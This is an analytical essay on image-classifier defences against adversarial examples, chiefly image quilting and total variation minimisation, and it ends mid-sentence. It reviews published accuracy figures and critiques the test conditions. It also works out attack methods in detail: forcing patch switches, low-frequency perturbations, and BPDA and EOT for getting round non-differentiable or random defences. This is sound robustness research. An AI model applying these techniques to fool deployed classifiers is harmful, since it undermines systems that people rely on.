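The patch database has to come from pictures that no attacker has altered. Guo and colleagues write that they selected their patches at random from the ImageNet training set, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. However, their released code takes only the first 20,000 pictures, crops and rescales each one at random, and cuts 50 patches from it. Image loaders of this kind usually list pictures class by class, so those 20,000 probably cover fewer than 20 classes. This may not matter much, because a 5-by-5 patch is too small to show much more than a shade, an edge or a bit of texture, though rare colours could lack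 a good match.

The smaller the patches, the more closely the quilted image follows the input, including its adversarial perturbation. If each patch were a single pixel, a million evenly spread colours would lie about 0.01 apart in each channel, close enough to reproduce most of a 0.03 perturbation. Patches as large as the whole picture would remove the perturbation, but the output would be a clean photograph of something else.

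### The size of the search

The released code uses an overlap of 2 pixels, so neighbouring patches start 3 pixels apart. In a $224 \times 224$ picture, the starting positions are 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 216, which makes 73 in each direction and $73 \times 73 = 5{,}329$ patches. Each patch has $5 \times 5 \times 3 = 75$ colour values. The patches cover only the first 221 pixels in each direction, so the final three rows and three columns of the output, about 2.7% of the picture, stay black.

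For each input patch $q$, the method looks for the database patch $p$ with the smallest Euclidean distance $\|q - p\|$ over all 75 values. Comparing every input patch with the whole database would take about $4 \times 10^{11}$ squared differences per picture. The code avoids this with Faiss, a library for fast similarity search. Faiss reduces the 75 values to 64 that retain most of the variation, sorts the database into 200 groups, and searches only the five groups closest to the input patch. If the groups are equally large, that leaves 25,000 candidates. Faiss also compresses each candidate to 16 bytes. The search can therefore return a patch that is slightly further away than the true nearest one.

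Even with these shortcuts, quilting is slow. The package's documentation says it takes too much computation to run during training, and recommends transforming the pictures in advance and saving them to disk.

### Joining the patches

A patch that matches its part of the input may still clash with its neighbours, and the joins could add false edges every three pixels. Guo and colleagues reduce these with a minimum graph cut, which serves the same purpose as Efros and Freeman's path but handles an L-shaped overlap in one step. The method links each pixel to its neighbours, with a heavier link where the old and new patches differ more. It fixes some pixels to the old patch and others to the new one, then cuts the set of links with the smallest total weight that separates the two groups. Each pixel takes its colour from the patch on its side of the cut.

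The released code seems to leave out half of this arrangement. It fixes the pixels outside the overlap to the new patch but fixes none to the old one. The minimum cut then severs nothing and gives the whole overlap to the new patch. If the code runs as written, each patch overwrites the edges of earlier ones, and a typical patch would keep only its top-left 3 by 3 pixels, or 27 of the 75 values that the search compared. The published experiments may have used another version, and the argument for the defence depends more on where the patches come from than on how they are joined.

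### Clean pixel values and attacked choices

Guo and colleagues argue that quilting should work because the output contains only pixels that the attacker has not modified. They add that real patches are unlikely to contain the structures found in adversarial pictures.

The database is too small to contain most of the fine patterns an attack can add. FGSM moves each of the 75 values in a patch up or down, which allows $2^{75}$ patterns, or about $4 \times 10^{22}$, while the database has only $10^6$ patches. For an attacked patch of clear sky, the nearest database patch will almost always be another patch of nearly uniform colour, so the replacement removes the attacker's pattern.

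Quilting builds the output entirely from clean patches, so an attacker cannot write pixel values into it directly. The attacker can still influence the output, because the choice of each patch depends on pixel values that the attacker has changed.

Picking one patch from a million takes about 20 bits, so 5,329 choices can carry about 106,000 bits, or 9% of the 1.2 million bits in the input. The mosaic needs much of that capacity to show a recognisable dog or teapot, but some of it could also carry the adversarial perturbation. Whether an attacker can exploit this depends on how much the input must change before one patch replaces another.

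### The smallest change that switches a patch

Let $a$ be the nearest database patch to the input patch $q$, and let $b$ be some other database patch. The attacker adds $\delta$ to $q$ and wants $b$ to be closer than $a$:

$$\|q + \delta - b\|^2 < \|q + \delta - a\|^2.$$

Expanding both sides cancels $\|\delta\|^2$ and leaves

$$2\,\delta \cdot (b - a) > \|q - b\|^2 - \|q - a\|^2.$$

For a given length of $\delta$, the left side is largest when $\delta$ points in the direction from $a$ to $b$, and it then equals $2\|\delta\|\,\|a - b\|$. The choice therefore switches once the change is longer than

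$$\frac{\|q - b\|^2 - \|q - a\|^2}{2\,\|a - b\|}.$$

This is the distance from $q$ to the flat boundary halfway between $a$ and $b$. DeepFool approximates a network's boundary by a flat one, but the boundary between two patches is already flat, so a single step is exact.

Suppose $q$ is 0.50 from $a$ and 0.52 from $b$, and $a$ and $b$ are 0.40 apart. The threshold is

$$\frac{0.52^2 - 0.50^2}{2 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.0204}{0.80} = 0.0255.$$

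An attacker who can shift every value by 0.03 can make a change of length $0.03 \times \sqrt{75} \approx 0.26$, ten times the threshold. If $a$ and $b$ differ equally in all 75 values, shifting 57 of them by one brightness level out of 255 is enough to reach the threshold.

The direction of the change matters here as much as it does for FGSM. If the signs are random, changing every value by 0.03 typically produces a shift of only 0.03 along the line from $a$ to $b$, and half the time the shift is away from $b$. Such noise would make $b$ closer than $a$ in about one case in five. With well-chosen signs, the attacker could succeed using a tenth of the permitted change.

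Once the switch happens, the output jumps from $a$ to $b$, a distance of 0.40. The input moved by only 0.0255, so quilting made the change about 16 times longer. Below the threshold, it would have removed the change altogether. Bit-depth reduction does the same to single values, while quilting in effect rounds 75 values at once to the nearest of a million patches. By contrast, the exact minimum of total variation minimisation without dropout never moves further, in Euclidean length, than the input did.

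The calculation considers one patch in isolation, and real pictures are more complicated. A third patch may become the nearest before $b$ does. That still changes the choice, but an attacker who wants $b$ in particular has to make it closer than every other candidate.

Neighbouring patches also share pixels. Away from the picture's edges, only the central pixel of a patch belongs to that patch alone, so a change that switches one patch also alters the patches around it. It is usually still possible to satisfy the conditions for all the patches at once, because the mosaic covers about 146,500 colour values, some 27 for each patch, while making $b$ closer than $a$ imposes only one condition per patch.

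The attacker can only influence the choice of patch within limits, though. After a change of length 0.26, patch $a$ is at most 0.76 from the altered input. Any patch that replaces it must be at least as close, so it is within 1.02 of the original input. This is a root-mean-square difference of about 30 brightness levels, compared with 15 for $a$ itself. The attacker cannot put a white patch in the middle of a dark coat, but can cause many small substitutions that all favour the same wrong label. To find them, the attacker must link the choice of patches to the network's output, which is harder because a discrete choice has no useful gradient.

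### One neighbour or ten

With $K = 1$, the method always takes the nearest patch, so quilting the same picture twice gives the same result. Guo and colleagues use $K = 1$ in their first two experiments and $K = 10$ in the later ones, so their description of quilting as inherently random applies only to the later experiments. The released code defaults to $K = 1$, which makes the defence deterministic.

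With $K = 10$, the method picks one of the ten nearest patches with equal probability, separately at each position. An attacker who replaces one of the ten candidates changes the output at that position only one time in ten. Guo and colleagues argue that this makes an attack harder because a perturbation has to work for the whole distribution of possible outputs.

The argument holds for any particular mosaic the attacker might aim for, but much of the randomness averages out over a whole picture. If the attacker replaces one candidate at every position, about 530 of the 5,329 patches in each draw will be replacements, and that number hardly varies from draw to draw. Some perturbations also change all ten candidates in the same way. If the attacker brightens a flat area, for example, the ten nearest patches are all brighter, whichever one the method picks. Choosing at random also makes the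 rebuilt version of a clean picture less accurate, since the tenth-nearest patch fits less well than the nearest.

### Quilting errors and smoothing errors

Guo and colleagues also quilted the photograph on which they demonstrate total variation minimisation. Total variation minimisation had removed nearly all the differences between the clean and attacked versions from the background, whereas after quilting the differences look smaller around edges and texture. Guo and colleagues conclude that the two defences work in fundamentally different ways, though they warn that quilting's own errors make its images harder to interpret. A single photograph is weak evidence, but the way the two methods work makes the pattern plausible.

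In flat areas, database patches lie close together because photographs contain many shades of sky, wall and shadow. A small change in the input can switch the chosen patch, so the mosaic follows the input closely. Patches with edges or texture differ from one another in many more ways, so they lie further apart. If all the distances in the example double, to 1.00, 1.04 and 0.80, the threshold also doubles, to 0.051. The same perturbation then switches fewer patches, but each switch changes the output more. Total variation minimisation, by contrast, is weakest near edges, where it removes the least of the perturbation.

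Neither method stops a smooth shift in brightness, and quilting may well be worse. At the paper's settings, total variation minimisation removes a shift of 0.03 from an isolated square up to about 8 pixels wide. Quilting matches patches only 5 pixels wide. If an attacker raises a flat area from 0.20 to 0.23 and the database has flat patches of both shades, the nearest patch to the brightened area is the one at 0.23, and the whole shift passes into the output. The attacker only needs to know that the database contains enough flat patches.

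The methods also damage clean pictures differently. Total variation minimisation mostly removes detail, whereas quilting replaces it with other detail. If the nearest patch is 0.50 away, as in the example, the values in that patch change by a root-mean-square of 0.058, nearly twice the size of a 0.03 perturbation. No attacker chose these errors, but a classifier trained on ordinary photographs was not trained on pictures made of mismatched fragments, so it may lose accuracy even without an attack.

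Guo and colleagues test quilting and total variation minimisation separately and count both among their best defences. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a rival defence, is therefore somewhat misleading when it says that quilting is unsatisfactory by itself and that Guo and colleagues added total variation minimisation for that reason. When Guo and colleagues combine the two, they apply each method separately and average the classifier's predictions for the quilted picture and for several total variation reconstructions. Averaging makes sense if the two methods fail in different parts of a picture, but it offers little protection against smooth shifts, which can pass through both.

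## Accuracy against attacks that ignore the transformation

Every attack in the 2017–2018 study by Guo and colleagues ignores the transformation $g$ and treats the network $h$ as if it received pictures directly. The test pictures come from ImageNet, and the basic classifier is a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that labels 76% of clean pictures correctly. Placing a transformation in front of it can therefore hardly raise accuracy above 76%.

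### Four attacks at matched strength

Guo and colleagues compare the attacks at equal normalised L2 dissimilarity, up to about 0.08. For each attack, they fix the number of steps and adjust one other setting until the perturbation reaches the target size.

| Attack | Steps | Setting that enlarges the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | step size |
| Iterative FGSM | 10 | step size |
| DeepFool | 5 | multiplier on every step |
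| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | multiplier on the finished perturbation |

For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the defence study sets the margin $\kappa$ to 0 and uses $\lambda = 10$ for every picture, without the search for the smallest workable $\lambda$ that Carlini and Wagner recommend. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018), a later paper with the same first author, reports a mean squared change of $2.78 \times 10^{-5}$ for the same kind of attack on a ResNet-50. That is a root-mean-square change of 0.0053, or a dissimilarity of about 0.013 in a picture with a root-mean-square value of 0.4. Reaching 0.06 would take a multiplier of roughly 4.5, so the Carlini-Wagner examples in the defence study are far from minimal.

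Without a transformation, FGSM changed 80-90% of the ResNet-50's predictions, and the other attacks changed nearly all of them.

### An unchanged network with cleaned pictures

In the simplest test, Guo and colleagues transformed the images before passing them to an unmodified ResNet-50. With either total variation minimisation (TVM) or quilting, the network classified 30-40% of the attacked images correctly. Quilting's accuracy hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger, but it was low from the start because quilting also made this network misclassify many clean images.

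Averaging over random crops did better, with 40-60% accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that a defence has to remove the perturbation. The method enlarges each crop from 90 pixels wide to 224, which stretches the perturbation without smoothing it away, so one that alternated at every pixel now alternates about every 2.5 pixels. Guo and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations are sensitive to their position and scale. They also point out that the network had been trained on random crops, which gave cropping an advantage over transformations that were not used in training.

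### Perturbations borrowed from another network

To remove that advantage, Guo and colleagues trained new networks on transformed pictures and tested them on the existing attacked pictures. The attacker had access only to the ordinary ResNet-50, so they call this a black-box test. With the new networks, quilting defeated 80-90% of the attacks, even at a dissimilarity near 0.08.

They then combined transformations by averaging predictions, and also tried other network designs. These are some of the accuracies at a dissimilarity of 0.06:

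| Attack | Quilting, ResNet-50 | TVM and quilting, ResNet-50 | Cropping, TVM and quilting, ResNet-50 | Cropping, TVM and quilting, Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.45% | 65.70% | 66.65% | 70.37% |
| Iterative FGSM | 65.59% | 65.84% | 67.03% | 71.52% |
| DeepFool | 65.20% | 65.80% | 67.11% | 71.47% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 64.11% | 63.99% | 65.31% | 70.50% |

The study's best result, about 71%, is in the right-hand column. Inception-v4 has a different convolutional design from ResNet-50, and much of its lead comes from being more accurate in general. It keeps 94-95% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the ResNet-50 with the same three transformations keeps 91-93%. Adding TVM to quilting on the ResNet-50 changed accuracy under attack by at most 0.6 points.

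The table has no column for a second network without any transformation. Perturbations made for one network often have less effect on another, so a plain Inception-v4 would also have classified some of these pictures correctly. Since the table doesn't show how many, we can't tell how much of the 71% is due to the transformations.

### Attacks on the retrained networks

In a harder test, the attacker has the retrained network and its weights, but still not the transformation. Guo and colleagues computed new perturbations against each retrained ResNet-50, again aiming for 0.06. The last column shows results for ensemble adversarial training, a rival defence.

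| Attack | Quilting | TVM | Cropping | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.55% | 31.37% | 49.52% | 69.15% |
| Iterative FGSM | 33.22% | 40.99% | 43.89% | 5.07% |
| DeepFool | 34.54% | 44.69% | 44.92% | 1.84% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 30.51% | 48.41% | 41.06% | 22.23% |

Quilting offers the most useful comparison because only the attacker's network differed between this test and the previous one. In both, Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on quilted images, picked patches from the ten nearest neighbours, and set the dissimilarity to 0.06. Accuracy fell from 65.45% to 39.55% under FGSM and from 64.11% to 30.51% under Carlini-Wagner, with the drops for the other two attacks in between. Quilting was present in both tests, so it cannot explain these drops of 26 to 34 points, and a good part of the black-box success must come from the attacker having the wrong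 network.

Cropping, a baseline, beat both TVM and quilting against three of the four attacks. Guo and colleagues nevertheless call TVM and quilting their strongest defences, which fits quilting's black-box results much better than it fits this table. They report in the abstract that the best defence eliminates 60% of gray-box attacks. TVM's accuracy under attack averages 62% of its clean accuracy, which is close to that figure, while quilting's averages about 50%.

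They also infer from the gray-box results that randomness is particularly important, because the deterministic transformations, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, did poorly here. But those two are also the mildest of the five transformations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of randomness from that of strength. An attacker who ignores $g$ also gains nothing from $g$ being predictable. Quilting was deterministic in the first retraining experiment, because it always took the nearest patch, and it still defeated 80-90% of the attacks.

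### Ensemble adversarial training and unequal attackers

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked pictures by including them in its training data. In the ensemble version, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017, some of those pictures come from attacks on other networks. Guo and colleagues used a network that Tramèr's group had released, which had trained on FGSM examples. (Their text calls it an Inception-ResNet-v2 and the caption of their table an Inception-v4.)

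The adversarially trained model did best by far under FGSM, the attack it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to 1.84% under DeepFool. Guo and colleagues calculate that their transformations are 18 to 24 times more robust than this model against DeepFool. Combining cropping, TVM and quilting raised their accuracy under that attack further, to 51.51%.

However, the two kinds of defence faced different attackers. An adversarially trained network's defence is entirely in its weights, which the attacker had. The attacker on the transformed systems did not have the transformation, which is half of the defence. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their side, but add that ensemble adversarial training has the advantage of being trained on one of the attacks. That advantage shows only in the FGSM row, so under the other attacks the comparison favours the transformations. When Athalye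 and colleagues later gave attackers the transformation as well, accuracy with TVM or quilting fell to 0%.

The ratios are also sensitive to small changes in accuracy because the denominator is so small. If the adversarially trained network had correctly classified one more picture in every hundred under DeepFool, the factor of 24 would have been 16.

### Solving the wrong problem

All of these figures measure how often the perturbations fail. The reasons they fail have to be inferred, although part of the explanation is that the attacker differentiates $h(x)$ while the defended model computes $h(g(x))$.

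Suppose that $g$ is a simple filter that deletes fine patterns and passes coarse ones. Suppose also that the gradient of the loss has a fine component of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a coarse component of length 1. An L2 attack of length 1 follows the gradient, so it has a fine part of 0.95 and a coarse part of 0.32. On the bare network it raises the loss by

$$3 \times 0.95 + 1 \times 0.32 \approx 3.16.$$

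The filter leaves only the 0.32, a tenth of the effect. An attacker who knew about the filter would put the whole perturbation into the coarse pattern and raise the loss by 1, more than three times as much as the uninformed attacker. The lengths 3 and 1 are invented, but with any filter of this kind, the failure of the first attack is little evidence of what the second could do.

Retraining adds another mismatch. A network trained on TVM output has learned from smooth images, but the gray-box attacker computes gradients on ordinary photographs, which the network never saw in training. Those gradients may be poor predictors of how the network behaves on $g(x)$.

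### Minimal perturbations and the decision boundary

For a linear classifier it is easy to work out how much of a perturbation a transformation has to remove to bring a picture back across the decision boundary. Let $m$ be the lead of the original label on the clean picture, and let the smallest successful perturbation reduce that lead to zero. If the attacker multiplies this perturbation by $s$, and the transformation then removes a fraction $f$ of it without otherwise affecting the lead, the lead becomes

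$$m\,\bigl(1 - s(1 - f)\bigr).$$

The original label returns when $f > 1 - 1/s$. The standard version of DeepFool enlarges its result by 2%, so $s = 1.02$ and removing 2% of the perturbation is enough. For Carlini-Wagner at a dissimilarity of 0.06, the estimate above was $s = 4.5$, so the transformation has to remove 78%. This calculation treats the network as linear, which it is not, but the gap between 2% and 78% is large enough to suggest that closeness to the boundary explains the results at weak settings much better than those at 0.06.

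Results from Prakash and colleagues fit this. They tested wavelet denoising, which splits a picture into patterns of different scales and shrinks the weak ones. On its own, it restored 95.4% of pictures under a Carlini-Wagner attack but only 40.6% under FGSM and 31.2% under iterative FGSM, although all three perturbations had dissimilarities between 0.03 and 0.05. They also found that in 38% of cases the wrong label had been the network's second choice for the clean picture. ImageNet has many pairs of near-identical classes, such as Indian and African elephants, and a modest change to a picture may be enough to switch its label from one to the other.

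Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, noticed that even saving attacked pictures to files and loading them again made classifiers more accurate on them. The files were in PNG format, which is lossless, but saving a picture normally rounds each value to one of 256 levels, which moves it by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues are unsure of the cause and mention normalisation during loading as another possibility.

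Guo and colleagues kept the margin $\kappa$ at 0 and scaled up the resulting perturbation, rather than raising $\kappa$ to get high-confidence examples. This is a weaker procedure, since it keeps a direction optimised for a small perturbation, whereas raising $\kappa$ optimises the direction for a larger one. Their results therefore do not show how TVM and quilting would fare against high-confidence examples, even ones computed on $h$ alone. By the formula above, such examples should be harder to undo.

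### Overfitting to the source network

An iterated attack can exploit quirks of the network it runs on. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compare this to overfitting. They treat finding a perturbation that fools one network as optimisation, and finding one that also fools others as generalisation. A single FGSM step instead "underfits" because it assumes that the loss is linear.

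The momentum iterative method is one attempt at a compromise. It follows a running average of past gradients, which keeps the attack from settling into a poor local optimum of the source network, and it placed first among the attacks in a 2017 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. If overfitting were the main reason denoisers work, momentum should help an attack get past them. It made very little difference in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who tested wavelet denoising on three ImageNet classifiers. Adding momentum to iterative FGSM lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 59.1% on one classifier and from 49.1% to 47.6% on another, and raised it from 62.4% to 63.9% on the third.

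In the quilting comparison, the effect is much larger when the attacker has a different network altogether. Attacks optimised for transfer should therefore matter most in the black-box setting, which produced the 71% figure, but Guo and colleagues did not include any.

### Why one FGSM step hurt total variation minimisation most

In the gray-box table, TVM's accuracy is lowest under FGSM (31.37%), the weakest attack on an undefended network, and highest under Carlini-Wagner (48.41%). Guo and colleagues do not discuss this 17-point difference. If they used all 50,000 test pictures, the sampling error is around 0.2 points, so the difference cannot be due to chance.

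Stronger attacks may overfit to $h$. FGSM takes a single step, which depends less on the details of $h$, so more of its effect might survive a change to the image. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues in 2025 are consistent with this. With wavelet denoising in front of an Inception-v3 classifier, accuracy was 27.9% under FGSM and between 57.5% and 61.7% under six stronger attacks. Random resizing and padding, which does not smooth the image, also did worst under FGSM.

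In the gray-box table, quilting and cropping both have their highest accuracy under FGSM, which contradicts the explanation that one-step perturbations simply survive transformations better. If they did, accuracy under FGSM should be lower in all three columns.

So the explanation probably has to involve the smooth pictures on which the TVM network trained. FGSM takes its only gradient at the unperturbed photograph. Each later step of an iterated attack starts from a picture that already contains adversarial noise, which is further from anything in the network's training data, and the gradient there may mostly reflect the network's reaction to that noise. TVM then deletes the noise, and the later steps have achieved little. A network trained on quilted pictures is used to mismatched fragments, so later gradients might stay useful against it. This would account for the opposite order of the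 two columns, but it is a conjecture. One way to check it would be to compute

$$\frac{\|g(x') - g(x)\|_2}{\|x' - x\|_2}$$

for each attack, with the same random draw in both terms of the numerator, and see whether more of the FGSM perturbation gets through.

### Fine-scale and low-frequency perturbations

TVM removes high-frequency patterns, meaning those that change sign every few pixels, so it should work well if adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency. *Guessing Smart* (2018), a paper on attacks that only query the target, starts from the observation that most methods produce such perturbations. Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, compared wavelet transforms of clean and attacked pictures and found most of the perturbation in the high-frequency bands. They did not simply delete those bands, because classifiers also rely on them for clean pictures.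 Prakash and colleagues disagree that adversarial perturbations are mostly high-frequency, and contrast them with the noise from replacing single pixels, which is.

Attacks may not need to produce fine patterns, even if most do. Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested this with the discrete cosine transform, which writes a picture as a sum of cosine waves. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on an undefended ResNet-50 but allowed it to use only the lowest frequencies. The last column below is based on the earlier estimate that TVM removes about $0.24/k$ from a square patch $k$ pixels wide.

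| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Narrowest half-wave | Attack success | Root-mean-square change | Amount TVM removes at that width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 pixel | 100% | 0.005 | 0.085 or more |
| lowest 1/8 | 8 pixels | 100% | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| lowest 1/16 | 16 pixels | 95.5% | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| lowest 1/32 | 32 pixels | 56.0% | 0.012 | 0.0075 |

In the second row, the attack adjusts only 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528 and still succeeds every time. Attacks evidently don't need fine detail to succeed, although the usual ones use it.

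The estimate suggests that TVM would erase most of these perturbations at 8 and 16 pixels because they are faint. However, their dissimilarities are only about 0.02 and 0.03, so an attacker allowed 0.06 could enlarge them. A dissimilarity of 0.06 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.024. At 32 pixels TVM would leave about 0.0165 of that, more than the 0.012 that fooled the network on 56% of pictures. At 16 pixels it would leave 0.009, which is too little, but at a dissimilarity of 0.08 it would leave 0.017, enough to fool the network on almost all pictures. This arithmetic is rough because it treats waves as flat squares and takes its thresholds from an undefended network. Still, it implies that an attacker who knew nothing about TVM could get past it with perturbation sizes in the range the original study covered.

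Quilting may be more vulnerable, because a half-wave of 8 pixels is already wider than a 5-pixel patch and so acts much like an even shift in brightness across the patch.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested JPEG compression at quality 75 and reduction to 3 bits, the same settings as in the defence study, but not total variation minimisation or image quilting. They used the boundary attack, which starts from a picture with a wrong label and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. The ordinary version made no progress against either defence. With low-frequency steps, the attack brought the mean squared change down to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, a dissimilarity of roughly 0.08. The attacker does not need to know $g$, but unlike the gradient attacks above, the search responds to $g$ because each answer comes from the defended system.

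The experiments by Sharma and colleagues are closer to a blind attack. They took the four best defences from the NeurIPS competition, each of which processes the picture before classification:

- a denoiser trained to preserve the classifier's outputs;
- random resizing and padding;
- a mixture of shearing, shifting, zooming and rotation;
- median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

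The researchers placed the same adversarially trained network, an Inception-ResNet-v2 from Tramèr's group, behind each of the four defences. They computed momentum attacks on that network alone, with an L-infinity limit of 16 levels out of 255. Attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded much more often than unrestricted ones. The low-frequency attack succeeded as often with the denoiser, which had won the competition, as without it. The four defences also added almost no protection against perturbations from other networks.

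Restricting the attack to high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies worked less well than restricting it to low ones, so the benefit does not come from searching a smaller space. Low-frequency perturbations also transferred no better between undefended networks. We would expect this if the defences had relied on perturbations being fine-grained. That reliance may also explain why cropping and resizing worked, although they do not remove noise. Moving a picture by one pixel reverses a pattern that alternates at every pixel, but hardly changes one that is 30 pixels wide.

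This carries over to TVM only to a limited extent. In the main transfer comparison, Sharma and colleagues kept the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction. The shortest of those waves changes sign about every 2.3 pixels. TVM would remove waves that short, though median smoothing failed to stop the attack. The limit of 16 levels is also generous, because it allows a dissimilarity of up to 0.16 in a picture with a root-mean-square value of 0.4. The low-frequency perturbations were visible at that size, so a defender could reasonably object that the attack was no longer subtle, although people could still recognise the pictures easily.

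Sharma and colleagues got a different result on CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures 32 pixels wide, where restricting the frequencies only weakened the attack. When the attack had direct access to an adversarially trained network, its success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 frequencies to 26.5% with the lowest four. Pramanick and colleagues also used pictures of this size, so their finding is weak evidence about photographs 224 pixels wide.

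### Pixel deflection's comparison and a later measurement

Prakash and colleagues propose pixel deflection, which replaces around 100 pixels, mostly away from the main object, with randomly chosen neighbours and then applies wavelet denoising. Like the experiments above, their tests use attacks that ignore the defence. The researchers compare pixel deflection with the quilting ensembles by destruction rate, the share of successfully attacked pictures that regain the right label.

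| Defence | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting | 0.611 | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.843 |
| TVM and quilting | 0.619 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.841 |
| Cropping, TVM and quilting | 0.629 | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.859 |
| Pixel deflection with wavelet denoising | 0.769 | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.981 |

The quilting rows were probably calculated from the black-box ResNet-50 accuracies of Guo and colleagues, not measured in a new experiment. Outside the FGSM column, they match those accuracies divided by 76% to within about 0.001. Unlike a destruction rate, this quotient also counts pictures that the attack failed to get misclassified. For FGSM, the same division gives 0.861, 0.864 and 0.877, about 0.25 higher than the printed values. If these figures are right, quilting does better against FGSM than pixel deflection, which scores 0.769.

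The test conditions also differed. Prakash and colleagues tested their defence, pixel deflection, on an unmodified network whose weights the attacker had, with dissimilarities of 0.02 to 0.05. The quilting figures are for retrained networks attacked with perturbations computed on a different network, at a dissimilarity of 0.06. Pixel deflection benefits from the weaker perturbations, while quilting benefits from perturbations that were not computed on the network under test, so the ranking is little evidence of which defence is better.

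In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Prakash and colleagues tested TVM as one of five denoisers applied after pixel deflection. Averaged over six attacks, accuracy was lowest with TVM, at 77.26%, and highest with wavelet denoising, at 87.5%. This is some evidence about TVM as a plain smoother, but not about the version with random dropout and a retrained network.

The 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues retests pixel deflection and wavelet denoising on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, but does not include TVM or quilting. The attacks target the classifier and apparently ignore any transformation applied before it. The perturbations were probably small, because the undefended accuracies match those in another of their tables, which gives a perturbation limit of 0.01.

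Pixel deflection without wavelet denoising did very badly, with accuracy between 1.7% and 28.1% across three classifiers and seven attacks. In the 2018 paper, pixel deflection alone had restored 95.4% of pictures under Carlini-Wagner. Wavelet denoising did better, at 47.6% to 64.2% under most of the iterated attacks, and adding pixel deflection changed little. Under Carlini-Wagner, the combination reached 53.4% on a newer version of ResNet-50. That is about 80% of the network's clean accuracy, compared with 98% in the 2018 paper.

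Zhang and colleagues found that saving attacked pictures to files weakened the attacks, so they passed the pictures to each defence directly from memory. They suggest this may have lowered the older methods' scores and so contributed to the gap. They were also promoting a competing defence, a network trained on examples from six of the seven attacks.

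## Attacks computed through the transformation

An attacker who knows the transformation $g$ can try to follow the gradient of the whole system, $h(g(x))$, instead of computing a perturbation on $h$ alone and hoping it survives the transformation. Guo and colleagues expected this to be difficult. They attribute the strength of total variation minimisation (TVM) and quilting to both methods being random and hard to differentiate. TVM solves a minimisation problem over randomly chosen pixels. Quilting picks patches from a database, which is a discrete choice, and the graph cut that joins the patches makes a smooth approximation harder to build. By the same reasoning, they consider a median filter a weak defence, because backpropagation can pass through it and every standard attack then works again. They also count being hard to differentiate as an advantage over adversarial training, which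 leaves the network differentiable and so open to ordinary attacks.

The experiments in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* test neither property, because none of the attackers tries to differentiate $g$. The paper leaves attacks designed for the transformations to future work, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published some in 2018.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues say a defence has obfuscated gradients when its design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

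- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation. Rounding is an example: its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds.
- Stochastic gradients depend on random draws at test time, so the gradient for one draw is a poor estimate of the gradient for the next.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very long computations, where the derivative is a product of many factors and shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

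TVM has elements of all three kinds of gradient obfuscation. Its dropout is random, its solver applies different rules to small and large differences, and a gradient would have to pass back through up to 100 iterations of the solver. Quilting clearly shatters gradients, and it is also stochastic when it chooses at random among ten candidate patches for each position.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, which accepted the paper by Guo and colleagues, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. In their reading, all nine were claimed to be secure against white-box attackers without a mathematical proof. Guo and colleagues' claim rests on their remark that a good $g$ makes an attack difficult even for someone who knows both $h$ and $g$.

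Obfuscation makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. The classifier $h(g(\cdot))$ can mislabel an image near $x$ whether or not an attacker can differentiate $g$, so a defence of this kind works only if the attacker has no other way to search.

### A substitute for the missing derivative

Backpropagation computes the output and the loss in a forward pass, then works back from the loss to the input in a backward pass, multiplying by the derivative of each operation. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real transformation in the forward pass but replaces its derivative in the backward pass with that of a similar, differentiable function.

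A denoiser returns a picture close to the one it received, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The gradient of the defended system then becomes

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x), y) \;\approx\; \nabla_z\, \ell(z, y)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

The attacker cleans the picture, computes the network's ordinary gradient at the cleaned picture, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. This requires running $g$ but not differentiating it. Bengio, Léonard and Courville used the same trick in 2013, under the name "straight-through estimator", to train networks that contain discrete or random units.

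The gray-box attacker of Guo and colleagues also follows a gradient of $h$. The two attacks differ only in whether they evaluate it at $x'$ or at $g(x')$. If $g$ has erased most of the last step, the network still gives the right label at $g(x')$ and the loss is still low, so the next gradient step pushes further. The gray-box attacker sees a wrong label at $x'$ and has no reason to continue. Using the identity as the stand-in on both passes gives the gray-box attack. Athalye and colleagues tried using a stand-in on both passes against two other defences. The attack failed completely against one and was many times less effective against the other.

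Each BPDA step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than one with exact gradients.

### Averaging over the random draws

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, looks for a perturbation that works across the random outputs of $g$. It raises the average loss over the random draws $r$ of the transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

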